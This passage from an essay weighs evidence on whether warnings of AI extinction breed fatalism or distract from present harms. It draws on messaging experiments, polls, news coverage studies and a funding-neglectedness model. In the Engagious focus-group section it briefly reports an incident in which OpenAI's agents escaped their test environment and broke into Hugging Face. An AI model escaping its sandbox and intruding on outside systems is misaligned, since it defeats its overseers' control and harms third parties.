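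Pinker's charge fits the third warning best, because people who believe that warning have been told that effort is useless. Researchers have also tested this warning the least. An experimenter who tells smokers to quit has to present quitting as a remedy, so health research contains almost no messages saying that nothing will help.

Pinker also blames a "drumbeat of doom", which people hear for years from many sources. Most experiments use one message, and in 194 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, researchers measured its effect within a day. A message that moves people to act at first might still wear them down if they heard it every week for ten years, especially if the danger stayed the same and their efforts seemed to change nothing. Or they might get used to it and stop listening. Researchers can't tell which would happen from such short experiments.

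## What people do when told that AI could end humanity

AI campaigners have more reason than health researchers to tell people that everyone might die, and since 2025 some have tested how the public reacts. Most advocates used to work quietly through experts and officials, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes some turning to protests, hunger strikes and other public campaigns. These campaigners want voters to press governments for action, but they disagree about whether to say outright that AI could kill everyone or to begin with lesser harms that people can already see.

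### The case for bluntness

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They conclude that anyone who builds one with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that it will kill everyone. They want an international treaty that forbids building one.

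If they are right, a softer message would mislead people about the danger and could also lead to the wrong laws. A government that hears mostly about lost jobs might pay for retraining, which would not stop any company from building superintelligence. In a June 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares gave another reason not to soften the message. He wrote that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so someone who sounds ashamed of worrying about extinction encourages them to think the worry is shameful. In his view, they are more likely to take the danger seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious threat.

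*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives similar advice. It says that people decide which views are sensible by listening to clever people they trust, so anyone who is worried should tell friends, family and colleagues candidly. It also makes a case for response efficacy by arguing that the danger can be stopped. Only a few thousand experts know enough to pursue superintelligence, it says, and they need enormous buildings full of chips from a handful of factories, so a government that made stopping them a top priority could do it. The article also lists small tasks for readers who can't change jobs, which is meant to give them self-efficacy.

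Blunt warnings of this kind are not fatalistic. The book's title is a conditional, and it implies that the remedy is not to build the machine. Yudkowsky has sometimes gone further, though. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay proposing that, since survival was unattainable, people should help humanity "die with dignity". The date left some doubt about how seriously he meant it. He also measured dignity by how much someone's work improved the odds of survival, so he still wanted people to work. But a reader who remembered only the phrase would have come away with the fatalism that worries Pinker.

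### The case for beginning with smaller harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also believe AI could cause human extinction, but they think saying so is a poor way to mobilise the public. They point out that three years of prominent warnings after ChatGPT's launch produced no mass movement. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, Google searches for "AI extinction" rose only to a low level. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. This is weak evidence, as they admit, since many people who search for a subject never act on it, and some act without searching.

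They name three psychological barriers to an extinction message:

- People avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they defend themselves by playing down the message or holding more tightly to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth. A story in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore seems unrealistic to them.
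- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child.

All three barriers would lead people to dismiss the danger or put it out of mind rather than despair. Russell thought Terminator pictures had the same effect. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the barriers from research on other subjects and have no experiments showing that they apply to AI.

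*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the same case from a technology entrepreneur's point of view. It attributes a different third barrier to the paper, that a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and leaves people feeling powerless. This barrier isn't in the paper, and it is closer to Pinker's view.

Schofield and Pavelchak's study of the nuclear war film *The Day After* had mixed results, and no wave of protest followed the film. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues cite the study when they say that the film mobilised the public, and suggest that it could do so because many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities.

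The choice of message also depends on which laws one wants. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even if all their hopes came true, the result seems unlikely to be the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

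How people react also depends on who they are. The LessWrong post reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Members of parliament can vote on laws, so they can act on a frightening argument.

### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their view in an online study of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

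They used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and a score of zero means that they picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

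| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation in scores |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive |
| Mental health | More often picked as least persuasive, largely because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average |

The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" pulled down the mental health theme, which averaged zero without it. When a theme has only three messages, one badly chosen message can make it look weak, and this could also have affected the result for existential risk.

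Existential risk was the worst or second-worst performing theme in most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

A bigger limitation is that some theme has to come last in a contest like this. The low score shows that people found the other messages more compelling. Without a comparison group that read nothing, we can't tell whether the extinction messages had any effect, or whether they made anyone give up. People were also judging what would move them, and they may have been wrong. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore worry people a lot without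 leading many of them to write to Congress.

The researchers are also campaigners. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want a message that works, which gives them a reason to test honestly. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey that June, and the same team then wrote the messages for every theme. They could have unintentionally written better messages for the themes they favoured.

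They add in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They regard people like themselves as unusual. If they are right, blunt warnings may recruit a few committed people and leave most others unmoved, and a national average would hide the effect on those few.

### Later tests

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to the LessWrong post, people read about different harms from AI and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest with 100, while job losses scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction scored lowest with 14. These scores compare the themes and are not percentages of people who acted.

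Extinction motivated people least in both the British and American results, but the two differ on jobs, which came first in the American contest. The trial has the advantage of measuring a real action, signing a petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter of the participants had signed by the end, though that figure covers everyone and not only those who read about extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If that is right, frightened people were neither more nor less likely to act than others, which would count against both the idea that fear mobilises people and the idea that it paralyses them.

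In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab also promised evidence that AI safety advocates could use immediately. It warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may not work elsewhere.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares two campaigns. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. At around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developers' plan failed. The post treats this as proof that extinction is the wrong message. But signing a petition is easier than going to a march, and the townspeople had a local decision to influence, while the London protesters had nothing comparable. The difference may therefore be due to efficacy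 rather than the subject of extinction.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, contains the most encouraging result for people who want to mention catastrophe. Engagious played messages to focus groups in July and August 2026, while participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

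Before the second round, details emerged of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them. Engagious recommends presenting harms people already see first, then the incident, then the possible catastrophe, and finally specific measures such as compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

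This order ends with a remedy, as the research on fear appeals would suggest. However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood and dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber. Focus groups are too small and informal to separate the effects of these changes. Participants in the first round supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those measures may not need to frighten anyone.

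Some participants doubted that the measures would work. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some conservative men feared that China would carry on if the United States restrained itself. Most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

Two smaller tests suggest that an explanation or a vivid example can raise concern. Noah Wilson, an advocate of AI safety, gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people were reporting their own change of mind just after reading an argument for it.

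*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends examples that are easy to picture, such as billions of AI systems earning money and renting more computers, rather than a machine copying a strawberry cell by cell. But Pinker argues that vivid stories make people overestimate unlikely dangers. A test can measure whether a message raises concern, but not whether that concern is justified.

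### What polls show about fatalism

Many people already say that AI may destroy humanity. In a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted by YouGov in October 2025, 53 per cent said this was somewhat or very likely, and 63 per cent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who gives up a chatbot will hardly affect the risk of extinction, so it isn't very strange that people who hold this belief go on using them, although SmarterArticles thinks it is.

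The belief may also be shallow, and survey answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an older survey, reported in *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked about 1,500 British adults to write down the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, against 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, 17 per cent picked AI. Some people may find the danger plausible when a pollster raises it but seldom think about it otherwise, and it would be odd to call them fatalists.

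More recent British polls found that many people fear AI and many want it regulated. King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the public, as well as students, young people and employers, for a study that Elena Simperl presented in *More fear than hope* (2026). ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41 per cent of the public were afraid of AI and only 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. Two-thirds wanted AI companies "closely regulated, even if that slows development".

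In September 2026, after another series of public warnings, the polling firm Opinium found that 69 per cent of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6 per cent wanted less. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37 per cent wanted developers to pause work on the most powerful systems "until stronger safeguards are in place", and 18 per cent wanted them to stop altogether.

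A mostly fatalistic public would have little reason to ask for any of this. But these totals cover the whole population, so they can't show whether the frightened people are the ones who want regulation. Someone can also want a pause without expecting one. To measure fatalism, a pollster would have to ask whether anything people do can still change how AI turns out, and these polls measure only how afraid people are and what they want to happen.

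Some survey results suggest that people feel powerless. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people saw AI as something that happens to them. Forty-two per cent thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. In Britain, according to the LessWrong post, 84 per cent worry that the government cares more about the tech industry than about keeping the public safe. People doubt that those in charge will prevent disaster, which doesn't mean they think it is certain. This doubt is a lack of efficacy, and it could come from watching governments as easily as from hearing warnings.

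In the Opinium poll, almost one in four British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. The poll is the most direct evidence that extinction talk affects behaviour, although people are not always right about their own reasons, and a question that mentions the warnings can prompt people to cite them. The result is also hard to interpret, because some may be boycotting the companies and others may be avoiding a subject that upsets them.

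Far fewer have joined a campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march to AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Inaction is normal in politics, as Fiske pointed out, and the people who stayed at home may have been unconvinced, busy or unaware of the march. The low turnout need not be a sign of despair, though Pinker could take it as one.

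### Distress, abandoned plans and violence

Surveys can show that people are unhappy about AI, but they seldom show that warnings of extinction are the reason. In Seismic's survey, 57 per cent of students felt daunted by the future, and 60 per cent worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. In the King's College survey, seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects. People who fear losing their jobs to a machine, or parents who fear what a chatbot may say to their child, would be distressed even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

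The evidence that people abandon their plans comes mostly from the press. In August 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Soares was not putting money into his retirement account because he did not expect the world to be around. The same month, *Forbes* described a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

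These decisions could do both people serious harm if the danger turns out to be small, and the belief behind them is clearly about extinction, not jobs. But although both had dropped a plan for the distant future, they were working full time to prevent the danger. They resemble the people who might have stopped saving in the 1980s but still marched against missiles. Journalists find such people easily because they work for organisations that talk to the press. A student who dropped out for the same reason and did nothing would be much harder to find, so these stories can't show which response is more common.

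The most serious case occurred early on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

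If the allegations are true, the link to extinction warnings is much closer here than in any survey. The man had read about the danger and discussed it with others who feared it. That doesn't show that he would have been peaceful without the warnings, and a single case can't show how often they have such an effect. Not every attack on an AI executive has this motive. Within two days, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots fired at the same house. Transformer also found people on Reddit and Instagram cheering the firebombing, and compares them with those who treated the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024 as a folk hero. Hostility to rich companies seems to explain the cheering better than fear of extinction does.

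Pinker's charge of fatalism doesn't predict this kind of violence, because someone who thought the outcome was settled would have no reason to attack anyone. His worry about radicalism fits it better. Transformer gives a similar explanation, in which most people can do nothing meaningful about the course of AI, and to a young man who believes that everyone will die if a company succeeds, burning down its headquarters may look like the lesser evil. On this account, the danger comes from believing in catastrophe and having no lawful way to act on that belief, so a campaign that gave frightened people something useful to do might reduce the risk of violence.

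## Does it draw attention and money from other problems?

Even a warning that left its audience calm and active could do harm if it took a minister's time or a donor's money away from something more urgent. This is Pinker's charge of diversion, and it combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **Worry:** people who become more afraid of an AI catastrophe become less concerned about other dangers.
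- **Attention:** newspapers, parliaments and regulators spend less time on other dangers.
- **Money and talent:** donors and researchers who would have worked on other dangers work on AI catastrophe.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, viewers may care about floods as much as ever even though the evening news has stopped covering them. Each claim also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Climate research doesn't lose a physicist to an AI safety group if she would otherwise have worked at a hedge fund.

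### The critics who point to AI's present harms

Pinker wants the attention to go to climate change and nuclear war, while another group of critics wants it to go to the harm AI already does. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Three days later DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied that it agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic images and text, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The institute wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

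Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender made the fullest case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of present harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They also describe employers who lay people off and hire them back on lower pay to correct a machine's output. Their argument runs roughly like this:

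1. AI products already on sale are hurting people, and regulators could do something about it.
2. The companies that sell these products help to spread warnings of extinction, which are based on poor science.
3. The warnings direct regulators towards imaginary machines.
4. Regulators therefore do less about the real harm, and the companies benefit.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, added that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. If so, people who were denied a loan by a biased system will have less say in the rules.

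The journalist Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, treats the diversion as deliberate. He argues that while tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, AI companies talk about future harm, which makes present harm look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control their creations. He points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, was repeating the warning of extinction, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. He says she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later.

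This sequence of events is suggestive, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons for wanting a weaker law, such as lobbying over costs or fear of falling behind the United States. The theory also fits some warnings much better than others. An executive who speaks of extinction and then offers voluntary rules may well be protecting his business, but the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would ruin that business. Nor do the companies' motives settle whether the diversion happened, since a warning could distract people, or fail to, whether or not it was sincere.

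*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds most of them poorly supported. One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made others worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, anyone making the distraction argument would still have to show that the investment drew attention away from present harms. The paper takes more seriously the claim that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

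### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Pinker's idea of a "worry budget" closely resembles the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can only worry so much, so when they become more afraid of one danger, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. After the 2008 financial crisis, researchers found some support for it in Britain and the United States, where people became less concerned about climate change as the economy got worse.

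COVID-19 was a much harder test, since almost everyone had a major new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was under fairly strict lockdown. If worry were finite, their concern about the climate should have fallen. Their answers hardly changed on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

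People in Britain stayed concerned about climate change during the pandemic but tweeted about it less. Evensen and his colleagues looked at about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people's attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, their attention to climate change fell, but they didn't worry about climate change any less. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. This makes sense, because attention takes time, whereas a parent can worry about a child's health and the mortgage at once.

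*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the research and calls it mixed. During the pandemic, concern about the climate fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. The finding that best supports Pinker comes from an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than when it dealt with the climate alone. This is close to what Pinker expected, but the added dangers were a pandemic and a war, which may compete for public money much more obviously than a hypothetical machine does.

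The pandemic is also an imperfect guide to AI. Evensen and his colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020, after years of news and protest. Concern about biased algorithms or chatbots is much newer, so a dramatic story about extinction might displace it more easily.

### What extinction headlines did to concern about present harms

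In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether such talk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

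Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The headlines described AI as a threat to humanity's existence for one group, the harm it does now for another, and its benefits for the third. The control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject and not the writing.

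Everyone then rated existential harms, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

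| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had evidently read them. Most of their ratings of present harms rose slightly, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The only sign of distraction in the three studies came in the second, where people who read about extinction thought that present harms would have less impact. After the correction, this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). It deserves some weight, but it didn't recur in the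 third and largest study, where the change was small and in the opposite direction.

In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be far worse than any number of lost jobs, so the equal ratings suggest that many of them weren't taking existential harm literally.

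The evidence is fairly strong that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or unemployment. Hoes cautiously concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

But the critics mostly object to how institutions divide limited time and attention, which these experiments did not test. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. The questions also reminded participants of present harms, which a newspaper front page filled with killer robots would not do. And participants saw five headlines on one occasion, whereas over several years editors might learn that stories about extinction sell, and officials might build their careers on preventing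 it, without any single reader becoming less concerned about bias.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

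The results also don't settle Pinker's version of the charge, that worry about AI makes people care less about nuclear war and the climate. The research on COVID-19 comes closer to testing that claim, and it suggests that people would remain concerned about these subjects but might talk about them less.

### What newspapers and legislators talk about

In 2023 *Nature* complained of doomsday talk "dominating debates about AI". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) lets us check this for the news. The researchers collected English-language articles published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

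| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About one article in fourteen mentioned an existential risk, so the topic hardly dominated coverage. When the researchers checked a sample, the model had put about 15 per cent of the effects into a plainly wrong category, but it would have to have missed most of the existential stories to change that conclusion. The count gives a front-page interview with a famous scientist the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. Existential risk also received almost four times as much coverage as AI's use of energy and water, a harm happening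 now. But *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries, found that news reports concentrate on tangible harms to society more than research papers do.

Shares of coverage alone can't show whether talk of extinction displaces other problems, because articles about discrimination might have been even more common without it. It helps to look at what happened when interest in extinction suddenly rose in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the letter asking for a pause and the May statement on extinction. Over the following months, Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright became more common than before. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker also gained Twitter followers faster than before. They were among the best-known opponents of the doomsday talk, so the argument about extinction may have brought them an audience.

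Every kind of interest in AI was growing at the time, which could hide some displacement. A statistical model that allows for this growth gives mixed results. When searches about existential risk were one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) higher than usual, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower than expected. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were higher by the same amount, and most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that only interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. The evidence is weak, but it gives little support to the idea that one subject was taking attention from the others.

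The critics mainly fear that regulation will suffer, so evidence from governments matters more than evidence from search engines. Their best example is the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Because a summit has a fixed number of sessions, some attention to one subject came at the expense of another. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. This is partly convincing, because an escaped AI would threaten every country, while one country can ban a biased hiring tool on its own. But it assumes that those bodies and governments were dealing with present harms adequately.

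American policy gives the critics less support. A few days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, welcomed its breadth. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He no longer thinks it holds for public opinion or for policy. In policy, he believes, people who worry about safety and people who worry about ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

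More recent evidence from legislatures supports the same conclusion. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared reports by AI committees in 18 American states with a catalogue of risks drawn from research. Sixty-one per cent of the reports raised discrimination and toxic content, but none raised the possibility of AI pursuing goals of its own. The reports therefore show no sign that talk of extinction had captured the committees' attention. Their discussions of risk were still often cursory, because the reports put more emphasis on AI's benefits. The hope of economic growth seems to have been the main competitor for the attention that Hanna and Bender want.

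*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what members said about threats, and control over workers another 19.5 per cent. Lost jobs, one of the harms that critics feared politicians would overlook, are therefore firmly on the agenda. But the study covered only debates about work, so it doesn't measure how often the same parliaments discussed extinction.

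Two dangers with the same source can share a remedy. Burning fossil fuels causes both climate change and air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and closing a coal plant reduces both. Similarly, a law that lets outsiders inspect an AI system before release could help them find both a bias against black patients and a dangerous ability. DAIR's agreement with parts of the pause letter suggests that such measures exist. But a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about a biased system already on the market.

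### The argument from neglectedness

Groups that work on AI's present harms don't seem to have lost funding when extinction became a popular topic. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms, though they didn't say by when. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these figures can't rule out a slower change, and the grants might have been larger still if nobody had been talking about extinction.

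Defenders of work on existential risk also reply more generally that their field was so small that it could grow a great deal without taking much from other problems. This is the argument from neglectedness. To make it precise, suppose that spending *S* dollars a year on a problem does an amount of good equal to *k* × ln(*S*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* reflects how important the problem is and how much people can do about it. Every doubling of the budget then does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of the next dollar is the derivative, *k*/*S*. If two problems have the same *k* and one receives a hundred times as much money as the other, the next dollar does a hundred times as much good when it goes to the one with less money.

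An invented example shows what happens when a donor moves money from a large field to a small one. Imagine that one field spends $10 billion a year and another $100 million, that *k* is the same for both, and that the donor moves $10 million:

1. The small field grows from $100 million to $110 million and gains *k* × ln(1.1), or about 0.095*k*.
2. The large field shrinks from $10 billion to $9.99 billion and loses about 0.001*k*.
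3. The gain is about 95 times the loss.

Climate change is like the large field, because governments, power companies and carmakers spend money on it. If the argument's assumptions hold, Pinker has little reason to worry about the few million dollars AI safety might take from work on climate change.

Nuclear war, his other main concern, is different. Governments spend enormous sums on their arsenals, but little of that goes towards the measures Pinker recommends, such as verified cuts. The independent groups that press for such measures are small. If their budget were also $100 million and a donor moved $10 million from them to AI safety, they would lose *k* × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105*k*, and AI safety would gain 0.095*k*, so the move would do slightly more harm than good. Neglectedness therefore supports taking money from crowded fields but counts equally against taking it from other neglected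 ones. It also counts against taking money from groups like DAIR, which are funded by grants of about a million dollars.

### Where the argument breaks down

All of this assumes that *k* is the same for each problem, but it may differ greatly. If the climate gets a hundred times as much money but a dollar is also a hundred times more useful there at any given level of spending, the neglected problem loses its advantage. If nothing can be done about a problem, *k* is zero and no amount of neglect makes it worth funding. For example, nobody spends money on the toxic killer gerbils that Pinker joked about, but that doesn't justify funding work on them. So the argument supports spending on AI risk only if the risk is real and research can reduce it, which is much of what Pinker disputed in 2018.

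Some people who take the risk most seriously ought to have doubts about tractability too. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the problem is too hard for today's researchers, another million dollars for technical research might achieve very little, however few people are doing it. The same money might do more if spent on work towards the treaty they propose.

The logarithm is also only a convenient guess. It implies that the value of the next dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero, which can't be true. A dollar can't fund a fraction of an experiment that needs a laboratory. Small fields may also have increasing returns for a while, because the tenth researcher has nine colleagues to learn from. A small donation to a very neglected problem could then do less good than the formula suggests.

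Pinker complained about the waste of brainpower as well as money, and more money can't always buy more brainpower. Suppose donors would gladly fund a thousand AI safety researchers, but only two hundred people can do the work well. Extra grants would then mostly raise salaries or pay for poor research, and the field would look neglected if measured by its number of researchers but not by its funding. Training or recruiting more people would be more useful, but it would draw them away from other work.

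The loss to their old field depends on its size. If 20 people move from a field of 200 arms control specialists to one of 1,000 AI safety researchers, again with the same *k*, arms control loses about 0.105*k* and AI safety gains about 0.020*k*, so the loss is about five times the gain. If the recruits are programmers who would otherwise have written software for an online shop, the problems that concern Pinker and DAIR lose nothing. Many people who work on AI safety have skills that an AI company would pay for, so industry seems likely to be their main alternative. But that is a guess, and only a survey of their earlier plans could test it.

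### Is AI risk still neglected in 2026?

The argument from neglectedness was strongest when Pinker's book came out, because few people outside a small field took extinction from AI seriously. That had changed by the end of 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, notes that the subject had by then come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The later polls and the support from British parliamentarians make it hard to call the idea neglected now.

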